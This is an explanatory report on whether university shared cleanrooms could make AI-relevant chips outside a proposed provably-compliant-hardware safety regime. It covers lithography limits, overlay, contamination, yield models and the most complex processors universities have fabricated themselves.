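# University cleanrooms and shared nanofabrication facilities as a source of chips outside industrial oversight

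## What shared nanofabrication facilities are and why AI safety proposals raise the question

A shared nanofabrication facility is a cleanroom with chip-making tools that many researchers and companies use for a fee. Universities own most of them, and government laboratories own some. Fine filters clean the air because a speck of dust can ruin a transistor. Users make lasers, medical sensors, quantum devices and experimental transistors, usually in very small numbers. The finished processors in phones and data centres come almost entirely from a handful of companies with very large factories.

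That concentration interests people who work on AI safety. Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and few companies can make them. Some proposals would therefore enforce safety rules through the chips, by designing processors to run only programs that have passed some check. Any such scheme depends on nobody making usable chips outside it. Shared facilities are an obvious place to look for a gap, since they have the same general kinds of machine as a chip factory and admit outside users. Whether they could undermine such a scheme depends on how complex a circuit people can make there, how many they can make, and what the access rules and export controls would catch.

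### How a chip is made

Chip-making begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon. The largest factories use wafers 300 mm across, while university cleanrooms often use 100 or 150 mm wafers. In deposition, the maker covers the wafer with a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, and then adds a coating of light-sensitive resist. In lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit, and a chemical developer washes away part of the resist to leave the pattern. Etching with a reactive gas or an acid then removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Doping adds small amounts of elements such as boron or phosphorus to chosen regions of the silicon, which changes how those regions conduct electricity and makes transistors possible.

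The maker then strips off the resist and begins the next layer, which must line up with the ones beneath it. The transistors are built first, followed by the layers of metal wiring that connect them. The process flow is the ordered list of steps that turns a bare wafer into working circuits. For a modern processor, it contains hundreds of steps and dozens of masks.

A wafer normally carries many copies of the same circuit. Each copy occupies an area called a die, and a saw cuts the dice apart at the end. Some laboratories skip the mask and draw the pattern directly with a focused beam of electrons. This method, called electron-beam lithography, is precise but slow because the beam traces the pattern piece by piece.

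A process node is the label for a generation of chip-making, such as 350 nm or 65 nm. The number once corresponded roughly to a dimension on the chip, but at recent nodes it no longer measures anything specific. The leading AI processors come from nodes labelled 5 nm or smaller. A node stands for a complete process flow that yields millions or billions of working transistors together, so its label is not comparable to the width of the finest line a university tool can draw. A university with an electron-beam writer that can draw a 10 nm line is still far from having a 10 nm node.

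### The shared facility and its neighbours

In a shared facility, visitors usually operate the machines themselves. A new user completes training, gets access to particular tools, books time on them and receives a bill. A large facility has to coordinate hundreds of instruments and thousands of users, according to MIT News' *Building connections across the research infrastructure* (2026), which describes an October 2026 meeting of people who run such laboratories. Attendees represented 25 laboratories and organisations with a common interest in NEMO, an open-source system for managing shared laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released NEMO in 2018, and individual facilities adapt it to their own needs.

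The tools cover the steps described above (lithography, deposition, etching, furnaces) and include microscopes and other instruments for inspecting the result. They are expensive to buy and to run. For example, New York City and New York University intend to open QFab, a shared plant for quantum devices in Manhattan, in 2030 at a cost of $284 million. Infobae's *Qué es QFab, la fábrica cuántica de USD 284 millones* (2026) reported that the university will supply $255 million, with about $100 million going to infrastructure and $155 million to the first ten years of operation. The plans include deep-ultraviolet lithography, which chip factories have used for decades and which a young company could hardly afford to buy. QFab is intended partly for commercial users and expects to support more than 100 companies in its first decade.

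Shared nanofabrication facilities are sometimes called "university fabs", but they work very differently from the factories that make commercial chips. A foundry manufactures chips to its customers' designs. The customer sends a design file and receives wafers or finished chips, and never uses the machines. The foundry's engineers keep the process flow fixed because thousands of identical wafers depend on it. A shared facility sells time on its tools, and each user brings a different process flow. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which has paid for much of the American network, even expects the sites it funds to accept the experimental risks of non-standard processes and materials, risks that a foundry manager would see as a threat to the production line.

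Some research institutes and national laboratories fall between these two. In a staff-run research fab, employees run the wafers through a fixed process, and outside researchers submit designs much as a foundry's customers would. Even when a university or government owns such a fab, it can have more in common with a small factory than with a shared cleanroom. The difference greatly affects what each can produce, and it is easy to miss when a news report calls both of them "research cleanrooms".

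A professor's private laboratory may contain an evaporator or a small lithography tool, but only the professor's own group uses it, and outside users have no right of entry. The National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI), the network of American university facilities that NSF set up in 2015, told its sites to count only open, shared facilities where researchers can use the tools themselves, and to leave out professors' laboratories and facilities that only provide a service (NNCI, 2026). But NNCI also recognises a "remote user", who contracts with a site's staff to have processing or measurement done, so a facility built around hands-on work may also do some jobs to order.

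The NNCI figures cover one kind of facility in one country. A complete count of places where someone could make a chip would also need to include private laboratories, staff-run fabs, and shared cleanrooms that never joined the network.

### The American network and its successor

Within those limits, NNCI provides the best available data on scale. Its 16 sites, each a university or a group of institutions, were in 16 states and together ran 71 facilities with more than 2,200 tools. From October 2024 to September 2025, the network had 15,263 users, who spent about 1.2 million hours in its cleanrooms and on its instruments. Roughly a quarter of the users came from outside the host institutions, and more than half of these outside users worked in industry.

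These numbers cover nanotechnology in general, not just chip-making. The list of 71 facilities includes a centre for biofilm engineering in Montana, several electron microscopy and X-ray laboratories, and a nuclear reactor programme in North Carolina. Perhaps two dozen of the 71 have a cleanroom with fabrication tools, judging by their names alone. The 1.2 million hours include biologists' time at microscopes as well as engineers' time at etchers, and NNCI did not try to standardise how its sites recorded them.

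Individual sites also differ widely from the average. The smallest had 280 users in the year and the largest 1,962, and recorded hours per site ranged from about 9,000 to 233,000. Across the network, the average user spent 79 hours in the year, or about two working weeks. That seems a plausible amount of time for making a few experimental devices or examining a set of samples. It is very little for taking a complicated circuit through hundreds of steps, although a determined user could spend far more time than the average.

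NNCI followed an earlier network that ran from 2004 to 2015. NSF spent about $165 million on NNCI over ten years, and the program's official term ended in August 2025. Thirteen of the 16 sites have since continued under no-cost extensions, which let grant holders keep working after the end date without new money.

The cleanrooms' income suggests that they could survive the end of the programme. In the network's last full year, users paid the sites about $57 million in fees, more than three times what NSF had spent on the network in an average year. The universities own the buildings and the machines. Federal support seems to have mattered more for how open the facilities were than for whether they existed, and the rules of the successor programme also suggest this.

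That successor is the National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure, or NQNI. NSF announced up to $100 million for as many as 16 sites over five years. The call for proposals, NSF's *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)*, offers each site between $500,000 and $2 million a year and forbids spending it on building, buying, maintaining or repairing physical infrastructure. The awards will mainly pay for staff who recruit and train outside users. Funding requires open access, the policy of admitting qualified users from outside the host institution. Sites must be open to researchers with any project of merit and charge academics from elsewhere the same fees as their own. They must also list their tools and prices on a public website that requires no login.

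The same document lists AI hardware among the research that the new sites could support, along with neuromorphic computing, which borrows ideas from the structure of the brain. Work on AI chips in a shared facility is therefore normal, and NSF encourages it. The document refers to energy-efficient "devices and circuits", which suggests new kinds of transistor or memory cell more than complete processors.

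The membership of the American network is unsettled for now. Proposals were due on 14 May 2026. The competition's entry on the federal grants website, NSF's *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)* (2026), listed 16 expected awards but no winners when the agency last updated it on 5 October 2026. NSF does not appear to have announced any awards by then, but this is weak evidence that it had made none, since agencies often publicise grants some time after making them.

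Similar networks elsewhere include EuroNanoLab in Europe, the Advanced Research Infrastructure for Materials and Nanotechnology (ARIM) in Japan, the Australian National Fabrication Facility (ANFF), and CMC Microsystems in Canada. In 2025 these four and NNCI formed a consortium called Global Nanolab. So far its members have pooled their online training material and connected their working groups on etching, lithography and deposition. They plan to invite more networks, but none of the current five is from China, South Korea or Taiwan, where much of the world's chip-making takes place.

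Global Nanolab exists to help technical staff learn from one another and has no supervisory role. Even inside NNCI, each site set its own procedures for admitting, training and billing users. Anyone who wanted a common rule for shared facilities would have to negotiate it with many institutions under several legal systems.

### The proposal to put safety rules into hardware

AI safety's dependence on control of chip-making is clearest in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that training AI systems to share human preferences will not be enough for safety. They wanted mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things, checked by machines before the system acts.

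Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme starts with a specification, a formal statement of what a program must or must not do. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. An AI system would then write a program and find a proof that the program meets the specification. A program that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula developed in his 1998 thesis. The chip checks the proof before running the program, and does not run it if the proof is missing or wrong. The two call hardware that works this way provably compliant hardware.

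The scheme relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. To find one, an AI system must search through candidates whose number grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and fast. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a checker for MetaMath, a computer language for mathematics, that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. A chip could therefore hold a simple checker, and no one would need to trust the AI system that produced the proof, however capable or deceptive it might be.

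For chips without the checker, Tegmark and Omohundro turned to regulation. They compared their regime to the approval of new drugs, except that enforcement would be automatic. Every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the checks. Their list of things to secure began with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. They also wrote that physical security requirements should prevent "rogue GPU creation" and rogue DNA synthesis.

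That item is needed because the proof covers only compliant chips. Tegmark and Omohundro likened the guarantee to a law of physics, because a compliant chip could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. But the same program would run on a chip without the checker. When they claimed that malicious users could not turn an openly published AI model to harmful ends, they assumed that the model would have to run on compliant hardware. No theorem establishes this assumption, so somebody has to make it true by controlling who manufactures powerful chips.

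A duty on companies that sell GPUs would achieve much of this, because there are so few of them. It might not cover a shared facility, which sells hours on an etcher and lets the user take the wafer away. The proposal could go further, because its "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware checks before it permits a physical action, could govern manufacturing centres as well as the chips they make. A university's lithography machine or etcher would then not run without proof that the job was permitted. The idea is coherent, but it would place thousands of scientists under controls designed for a kind of chip that hardly any of them are trying to make. That burden would be hard to justify unless shared facilities could produce chips that matter for AI safety.

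### What "unsanctioned" means

An unsanctioned chip, in this context, is one made without the approval or built-in checks that a proposed regime would require. The term does not refer to trade sanctions or imply that the maker has broken a law. The regime does not exist yet, but if it took effect tomorrow and covered every chip regardless of computing power, a student's practice circuit and nearly every processor now in use would be unsanctioned.

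The closest existing rules in the United States are export controls, but they offer only a partial comparison because they apply mainly to transfers, such as sending a machine or a chip abroad or releasing controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national. Making a chip domestically for one's own use does not appear to be a transfer. Another statute, in the United States or elsewhere, might require approval for certain kinds of chip, but the definition does not depend on whether one does.

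Whether a shared facility poses a problem depends largely on what "sufficiently powerful" means. A regime with a high threshold would ignore any chip too weak to run a dangerous AI system, so a facility that could make only weak chips would pose no problem. A low threshold would cover far more chips and far more places. The number of chips also matters, since people run large AI models on many processors at once, and a chip that is harmless alone might matter in a group of ten thousand.

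Shared facilities are "outside industrial oversight" only in the sense that rules placed on foundries would not cover them. Foundries see their customers' designs, know who the customers are and count the wafers they ship, so a regime could place its duties on them and expect to cover most advanced chips. Shared facilities do have some supervision, since staff train the users and the facility keeps booking and billing records. But those arrangements were designed to protect people and equipment and to recover costs, not to establish what a finished circuit can compute.

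## What limits the complexity of a circuit made in a shared cleanroom

The width of the finest line a laboratory's tools can draw, called resolution, does not by itself determine integration, the number of transistors the laboratory can make work together on one die. Shared facilities advertise resolution because most of their users care about it. A physicist who needs one good quantum device can make a hundred on a wafer, test them all and keep the best. Someone making a processor can't pick out the best transistors this way, because nearly all of the processor's transistors and wires have to work at once.

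### What the lithography tools can draw

The simplest lithography tool in a shared facility is the contact aligner. It presses a mask against the wafer and shines ultraviolet light through it, so the pattern on the wafer is the same size as the one on the mask. The Stanford Nanofabrication Facility lists contact aligners with a resolution of 1.5 micrometres (µm), or 1,500 nm. *Lithography*, an equipment list from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), gives about 2 µm for similar machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an aligner that prints features as small as 0.8 µm. Contact aligners are quick to learn, but the mask can pick up a particle from one wafer and print the same fault on the next.

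A maskless writer uses a laser to draw the pattern directly from a computer file. It suits research because a user can change the design without ordering a new mask. But its resolution is not much finer than a contact aligner's. NNCI's *Heildelberg MLA 150* lists a minimum feature of about 0.5 µm for one of Stanford's writers, and the University of Chicago's *Lithography* lists 1 µm for direct writing there. The writer at RIT reaches about 0.8 µm with one writing head and only 4 µm with the other.

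A stepper projects the pattern onto the wafer through a lens, without contact. In most steppers the lens shrinks the mask's pattern to a fifth of its size, which also shrinks small errors in the mask. Many universities have an i-line stepper, which uses 365 nm ultraviolet light. The one at nano@stanford, the umbrella organisation for Stanford's shared facilities, can print features as small as 450 nm. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Operations Manual* gives a minimum of 350 nm for a similar machine, and NIST's *NanoFab Tool* gives 280 nm.

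Deep-ultraviolet steppers use a laser with a wavelength of 248 nm and can print finer patterns. The stepper at the University of California, Santa Barbara, can print isolated lines at 150 nm and dense patterns at 200 nm, according to UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper 3 (ASML DUV)*. Cornell's stepper prints 200 nm features, according to NNCI's *ASML 300C DUV Stepper*. *Critical Dimension Enhancement for DUV Photolithography on the ASML 5500/300* describes how Calderon and Clarkson (2015) printed 150 nm isolated lines on the stepper at the University of California, Berkeley. They switched to a new resist that forms a thinner coat, then varied the dose and focus until the lines printed well.

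All six steppers belong to a family that the Dutch company ASML introduced in the 1990s. Chip factories have since moved to shorter wavelengths for their most advanced layers, most recently to extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm.

Electron-beam lithography can make far finer features. The University of Chicago gives a figure of 8 nm for its system, and in 2012 NIST listed a writer that could produce lines under 10 nm. According to *Stanford University Fab Resources*, a page from the US AI hardware research consortium NW AI Hub, Stanford's shared facilities have two electron-beam systems and let users build structures with features as small as 5 nm. But the method is slow, and even with unlimited time, a university would not get a leading-edge process from fine lines alone.

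A stepper also limits the size of a die, because it exposes one field at a time. The largest field at nano@stanford is 18 by 22.4 mm, or about 4 cm². At RIT it is 22 by 22 mm, or 4.8 cm², and the largest rectangle that fits in UCSB's field has about the same area. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has a die of 8.14 cm². Any of these steppers would have to print it in at least two pieces, and the wires would have to line up where the pieces met. Users at UCSB Nanofab have successfully joined patterns from several masks, so the field size is not an absolute limit.

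### Lining up the layers

Overlay is how accurately a new layer lines up with the layers beneath it. A transistor works only if its gate crosses the right strip of silicon and its contact holes land on the right regions. If the overlay is poor, the designer has to make everything larger to leave room for error.

The university steppers are reasonably balanced between overlay and finest feature. Stanford's has an overlay of 90 nm and a finest feature of 450 nm, a ratio of one to five. RIT's overlay is better than 50 nm, with a finest feature of 350 nm, and Cornell's is better than 45 nm, with a finest feature of 200 nm. UCSB Nanofab describes its overlay as better than 30 nm, but lists only 50 nm in its specifications. These figures are approximate. NNCI's *ASML PAS 5500/60 i-line Stepper* lists 60 nm for the Stanford machine, a third less than Stanford's own figure.

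An electron-beam writer can draw lines finer than its alignment error between layers. The one NIST listed could draw a line less than 10 nm wide, but its guaranteed alignment to an earlier layer was only within 15 nm. A 10 nm contact hole aimed at the centre of a 10 nm line could therefore miss it completely. A researcher making one experimental transistor can work around this by making several and keeping the one that lined up, or by drawing only the critical line finely and everything else large. Neither method works for a circuit in which every transistor has to be both small and correctly connected.

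Isolated lines are also a poor guide because logic circuits need lines packed close together, and light from one opening in the mask spills into the next. The UCSB stepper can therefore print a 150 nm line on its own but needs 200 nm in a dense pattern. UCSB Nanofab calls features of 300 nm and above relatively easy and recommends unusually flat wafers for uniform features at or below 200 nm. Its users can also order masks with optical proximity correction, which makes small additions to the pattern to compensate for rounded corners and shortened lines. Commercial foundries use the same technique, but their engineers tune it to one fixed process.

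Measurements from Berkeley show the gap between resolution and integration. In the 1990s, its Microfabrication Laboratory ran a baseline process, a standard process flow that it repeated every month alongside its users' own work. The process made CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits, which pair two opposite types of transistor so that little current flows except during switching. Nearly all modern processors use CMOS. The process used 4-inch (about 100 mm) wafers and two layers of metal wiring. Rodriguez designed a test chip for it, described in *Electrical Testing of a CMOS Baseline Process* (1994).

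One of his tests looked for the narrowest line that would print, using 24 ladder-shaped patterns of polysilicon, the form of silicon used for the transistors' gates. Each ladder had one more rung than the last, and each extra rung was 0.1 µm narrower. A rung that printed gave the current another path and lowered the ladder's resistance. Resistance fell with each added rung down to the one 0.6 µm wide, but the 0.5 µm and 0.4 µm rungs did not lower it further, so they had not printed. Yet the smallest transistor the baseline could produce reliably was 2 µm, more than three times the width of the finest line.

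His other measurements help explain the difference. On six dies from one wafer, the polysilicon layer was misaligned by 0.02 to 0.31 µm in one direction. An error of 0.31 µm is about half the width of a 0.6 µm line but less than a sixth of the width of a 2 µm line. Lines drawn 2 µm wide came out between 1.79 and 1.88 µm. The average resistance of the contacts between metal and silicon varied from about 24 to 33 ohms across the six dies. A circuit designer has to plan for the worst die, so the design rules required contact holes 3 µm square and metal wires 3 µm wide and 3 µm apart.

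RIT similarly documented a 2 µm CMOS process with two layers of aluminium and contacts 4 µm across, although its stepper can print 350 nm features. RIT may also have run finer processes, and a teaching institution has reasons to prefer one that tolerates errors. Still, judging the complexity of its circuits from the stepper alone would suggest transistors almost six times smaller in each direction than the documented process allows, and so more than thirty times as many on a die.

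### Contamination, drift and missing steps

Sharing a cleanroom causes more problems for the other steps in making a chip than for lithography. Users of a research cleanroom bring in many materials that a silicon factory would keep out. Gold and copper diffuse quickly through hot silicon and make transistors leak. Sodium in the insulator under a gate changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. One contaminated wafer can leave enough of these elements in a furnace to affect later wafers, including those of other users who have never worked with the material.

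Facilities control contamination by separating their tools. The Stanford Nanofabrication Facility assigns each tool to a cleanliness group, and Stanford has a separate 3,000-square-foot cleanroom for materials that are incompatible with conventional CMOS, according to NW AI Hub. Smaller facilities have less room to separate tools. The University of Notre Dame's *Facilities* describes a single 9,000-square-foot facility for both CMOS and III-V semiconductors, compounds such as gallium arsenide. Gallium and arsenic both act as dopants in silicon, so the two kinds of work need careful separation. The more a facility separates its tools, the fewer a silicon user can safely use, and every step of a long process flow has to use the clean ones.

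A machine's behaviour drifts as parts wear and films build up inside it, and in a shared facility it also changes because the previous user ran something different. According to Rodriguez, Berkeley needed a monthly baseline run because its customers and recipes were so varied. Staff could compare each run with earlier ones to find which part of the process needed attention. At UCSB Nanofab, staff regularly measure line widths and particles on the deep-ultraviolet stepper, while each user finds the right settings for a particular pattern by printing it at a grid of doses and focus positions. These measures keep individual tools in good order, but they cannot guarantee that a recipe developed for the twentieth step will still suit the wafer after a change in the nineteenth.

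Most users have no standard flow to follow. They combine steps that staff or other users have tested separately, and find out afterwards how the steps affect one another. For example, a hot furnace step late in the flow makes dopants from an earlier step spread further. Combining steps is difficult enough to support a service business. MOSIS 2.0, a chip-prototyping programme at the University of Southern California, offers access to seven university cleanrooms in Southern California, along with engineers who will develop a customer's process flow, oversee the fabrication and add quality checks at each critical step. With such help, a shared facility could probably make more complex circuits than its ordinary users do, but the engineers would have to develop the flow before the facility could produce a useful wafer.

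Wiring also limits complexity. University processes often have two layers of metal, as at Berkeley, RIT and Shanghai Jiao Tong University (*CMOS Process*). CMC's *TSMC 0.35 µm CMOS Process Technology* lists four for a commercial process of the mid-1990s generation, and recent processors have more than ten. With only two layers, one typically carries wires across the chip and the other carries wires up and down, so designers must space the transistors out to make room for connections, and the chip holds fewer transistors than lithography would allow.

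Adding layers is hard because each one makes the surface less flat. Rodriguez ran long, winding metal wires over a flat surface and over rows of polysilicon lines. In five of the six dies he tested, crossing the lines raised the resistance by about 70% to 90%, which suggests that the metal had thinned where it stepped over them. In the sixth, the wire had broken. Six dies are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the mechanism is general. Factories solve this problem with chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds the surface flat before the next layer of metal is added. Some shared facilities, including Notre Dame's, have the equipment, but polishing leaves particles and scratches unless it is closely controlled.

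Finally, some facilities lack a machine that the flow needs, such as an ion implanter. This machine fires a measured dose of dopant atoms into the wafer at a chosen energy, which sets how deep they go. CMOS generally needs several implants at different stages because its two types of transistor require different doping. The University of Notre Dame's long equipment list includes electron-beam lithography, several kinds of etching and mask making, but not ion implantation. Its users presumably send wafers to an outside company for that step. This is normal practice and does not rule out a working circuit, but it adds days or weeks to every run, and the wafers may return with new particles or with contamination that bars them from the clean tools.

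### How yield falls with the size of a die

All these problems reduce yield, the share of dies that work. Most yield calculations begin with defect density, the number of faults per square centimetre that stop a circuit from working. Rodriguez listed typical faults: a particle in the resist that breaks a metal line, a solid particle that joins two lines, a pinhole in an insulating layer, and metal too thin to cover a step.

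Suppose such faults land at random and independently, with an average density D. A die of area A then receives A·D faults on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the probability that it receives none:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Yield falls exponentially as die area grows. At an assumed density of 5 faults per cm², a die of 0.1 cm² has a yield of 61%. A die of 1 cm² has a yield of 0.7% at the same density, because ten areas the size of the smaller die must all be free of faults. Even at an assumed density of 1 fault per cm², an accelerator die of 8.14 cm² would have a yield of 0.03%, or about one working die in 3,400. A 100 mm wafer has room for at most nine such dies, so a facility would have to complete about 380 wafers for each working chip. For half of these dies to work, the fault density would have to be about 0.085 per cm².

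The defect densities of 5 and 1 are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. Rodriguez wrote that the defect density of Berkeley's process was still undetermined, which is partly why he put several types of fault detector on the test chip. Measuring it properly requires running many wafers through the same process, and few research groups have a reason to do that. A given facility's true defect density could easily be several times higher or lower than the assumed values, and the exponential in the formula magnifies any error.

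The formula is also inaccurate because real faults cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may put twenty faults on one die and none on its neighbours. Clustering raises the yield for a given average fault density, since a die with twenty faults is no worse than a die with one. Engineers often allow for this with the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, a typical textbook value, the estimates change as follows.

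| Die area | Assumed defect density | Yield, independent faults | Yield, clustered faults (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm² | 5 per cm² | 61% | 64% |
| 1 cm² | 5 per cm² | 0.7% | 8% |
| 8.14 cm² | 1 per cm² | 0.03% | 4% |

The yield of the small die hardly changes, but that of the large one rises more than a hundredfold, so the 0.03% figure is not a firm prediction. Designers of large accelerators also include spare sections and switch off faulty ones, which raises the yield further.

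Neither formula covers mistakes that ruin a whole wafer, such as the wrong furnace temperature, a misaligned mask or an etch that ran too long, so the actual yield can be lower than either predicts. A foundry has removed most such mistakes from a mature process. In a new flow at a shared facility, they may well cause more losses than stray particles do, and the yield of even a tiny die can be zero.

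A longer process flow gives a wafer more chances to fail. If a wafer has a 99% chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, only 13% of wafers remain after 200 steps (0.99^200). At 99.9% per step, 82% would remain. Actual steps are not equally risky, and some mistakes are reversible. For example, the user can wash off a badly printed layer of resist and try again if someone notices the problem before the etch. Still, a 99% survival rate that would satisfy most people carrying out a single research step is far too low for a long flow.

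Yield and line width together determine how many working transistors a chip can have. In the Berkeley process of 1994, metal wires repeated every 6 µm. On the rough assumption that each transistor and its share of the wiring took up ten 6 µm squares, a square centimetre would hold about 280,000 transistors. With 5 independent faults per cm², a 0.1 cm² die with 28,000 transistors would work about 61% of the time, and a 1 cm² die with all 280,000 less than 1% of the time. Shrinking the whole layout from 2 µm to 0.35 µm would fit about 900,000 transistors on the smaller die. Its yield would fall below 61%, though, because particles too small to harm a 2 µm line can cut a 0.35 µm one. A facility that buys a finer stepper therefore also needs cleaner processing to gain the full benefit.

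### A flow short enough to teach

A short flow avoids many of these losses. At 99% yield per step, a ten-step flow would lose only about a tenth of its wafers. Berkeley also teaches a course in which students make working transistors themselves. *Lab Report 1* (Hui, Aggarwal and Hsieh, 2025) documents one student run, which used ten main steps, four masks and a single layer of aluminium on a 3-inch wafer. The run produced only NMOS transistors, one of the two types that CMOS combines. NMOS-only circuits take fewer steps to make than CMOS circuits but draw current even when idle.

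The course also avoids the most demanding equipment. Students doped the sources and drains by spreading a liquid containing the dopant over the wafer and heating the wafer to 1,100 °C, whereas a modern CMOS process would use an ion implanter. Teaching assistants grew the first oxide layer and deposited the polysilicon. The finished wafer carried individual transistors, ring oscillators (loops of simple logic gates used to measure switching speed), and mechanical structures such as tiny cantilevers.

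Hui and colleagues reported that the wafer survived intact and that its devices worked. Their measurements also show how much error such simple circuits can tolerate. The insulating oxide under the gates was 109 nm thick, where their calculation predicted 87 nm. After the students etched the gate layer, the edges of its test patterns were off by an average of 1.2 µm, and by 0.5 µm on the 2 µm pattern. They could not monitor the acid etch of the first oxide in progress, so they found the right etching time by experiment. When resist spread unevenly, they applied it again.

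The course's test patterns and the 1994 baseline's transistors were both 2 µm in size. The baseline added the second type of transistor, a second layer of metal and monthly measurements that staff could use to trace a fault to the step that caused it. Students with a ten-step flow can manage without those measurements because they can see most faults by inspecting the wafer under a microscope after each step. In a 200-step flow, many faults would stay hidden until the final electrical test, after weeks of work on the wafer.

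## The most complex circuits university facilities have made

Finished circuits can be used to check these limits, but only if a university made the chip as well as designing it. Commercial foundries made many of the chips that universities announce. In 2016, engineers at the University of California, Davis, presented KiloCore, a chip with 1,000 small processors and 621 million transistors. They designed it, but IBM manufactured it on a 32 nm process, so it shows their skill in circuit design but not what a campus cleanroom can produce.

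### Designed on campus, made in a foundry

Universities have sent chip designs out to be made since about 1980. MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California that long predates the MOSIS 2.0 programme, had university designs manufactured, and thousands of engineering students got their first chip through it. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues (2023) reported in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* that by then MOSIS offered processes from 350 nm down to 12 nm at companies including TSMC, Samsung and Intel. They counted about thirty university design projects at 22 nm and 16 nm over five years.

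Rules on foundries would cover the university chips that foundries make. Only circuits whose transistors and wiring were both made in a campus cleanroom show what shared facilities can produce.

Some chips are made partly in a university facility and partly in a commercial foundry. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of circuits made from atomically thin materials, describes a flash memory chip whose makers built the storage cells on top of a commercial CMOS chip. About 94% of the cells worked. Because a foundry made the CMOS transistors, the complexity of the whole chip overstates what the university fabricated.

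### Carbon nanotube processors

The best-known processors that universities have made themselves use transistors made from materials other than silicon. Several use carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon atoms between one and two nanometres across. In a nanotube transistor, a set of these cylinders forms the channel, which conducts current when the gate switches it on.

A Stanford group built the first nanotube computer in 2013, with 178 transistors, all of them p-type. Scientific American's *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors* noted that it worked on one bit and had a single instruction. That instruction subtracted one number from another and then chose the next step according to whether the result was negative. The group wrote programs that repeated it to imitate 20 instructions from MIPS, a commercial instruction set. The computer switched between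 counting and sorting numbers, with its program and data in an external memory. Its features were about 1 µm across, and it ran at about 1 kHz.

MIT Technology Review's *The First Carbon Nanotube Computer* (2013) reports that Subhasish Mitra, one of the project's leaders, compared the carbon nanotube computer's capabilities to those of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004. The comparison is generous, because the 4004 had 2,300 transistors and ran about 700 times faster. The two are alike only in that either could perform the same calculations given enough time and memory.

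Much of the work took place on campus. In his slides, Mitra credits the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility with growing aligned nanotubes across a whole quartz wafer, and the group then transferred them to another wafer. One doctoral student, Max Shulaker, did all the fabrication. A photograph in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford engineers build first computer based on carbon nanotube technology* shows him holding a wafer filled with the computers. Mitra told Scientific American that it was "not a one-off computer", but neither his remark nor the photograph establishes how many of the computers worked.

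Shulaker later led a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that made a larger processor, RV16X-NANO. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) reports that it has 14,702 transistors, 83 times as many as the Stanford computer, and includes both types that CMOS requires. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also use. To keep the circuit small, the designers cut the data width from 32 bits to 16 and the number of registers, which hold values during a calculation, from 16 to 4. The group tested all 31 instructions, and the first program printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs."

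The process had a node of about 1 µm and more than 100 steps, many more than Berkeley's students carry out. It also had five layers of metal, compared with the two common in university processes. The group ran the processor at 10 kHz, the limit of the test equipment. The group's design software estimated a maximum of 1.19 MHz.

Christian Lau, one of the two lead authors, made all the wafers and packaged the chips. Hills and colleagues did not name the cleanroom, but one researcher doing all this work suggests a laboratory where users operate the tools themselves. Tom's Hardware's *MIT Engineers Build 15,000-Transistor Carbon Nanotube RISC-V Chip* named the foundry SkyWater as a later partner, probably to move the process into a commercial plant. The group designed the chip with standard commercial software and used nanotubes in a liquid similar to one on sale. Each 150 mm wafer had room for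 32 dies, but Hills and colleagues did not report how many processors worked.

The group had to solve two problems to get that far. First, nanotubes clump together, and the clumps act as particles that ruin circuits. The group coated the wafer with a polymer that held single nanotubes in place, then shook the clumps off with ultrasound in a solvent, which reduced the number of clumps more than 250-fold. Second, about one nanotube in 10,000 behaves as a metal and never switches off properly. Hills and colleagues calculated that a circuit with a million logic gates would need nanotubes 10,000 times purer than any available. But some combinations of gates tolerate a metallic nanotube much better than others, so they restricted their design software to those combinations. The circuit then needed no purer material, though it took up at most 20% more area.

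This process may be able to make more complex circuits than the processor. On one test die, all 14,400 logic gates worked, a total of 57,600 transistors. But a grid of identical gates is easier to make than a processor, which also needs thousands of different connections to be right.

An earlier nanotube chip had even more transistors, which was possible because its design was repetitive. In 2017 Shulaker, Mitra and colleagues described a gas sensor with about two million nanotube transistors, half to detect gases and half to process the readings, above a layer of conventional silicon circuitry. The sensor layer repeats one element about a million times, so a few dead elements hardly alter the reading, whereas one dead transistor in a processor can make every program give the wrong answer. Transistor counts are therefore a fair measure of a cleanroom's ability only when the circuits compared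 are about equally sensitive to faults.

### Processors in two-dimensional materials

Other groups make transistors from sheets a few atoms thick, most often molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂). *A microprocessor based on a two-dimensional semiconductor* (2016) describes an early processor of this kind. It had 115 transistors, worked on one bit at a time and used four instructions, one of which did nothing. About 80% of the arithmetic units worked when tested separately, but only a few percent of complete processors did. *Chips in the Flatland* attributes most of the defects to transferring the fragile film to the wafer, and estimates the processor's top speed at 2 to 20 kHz.

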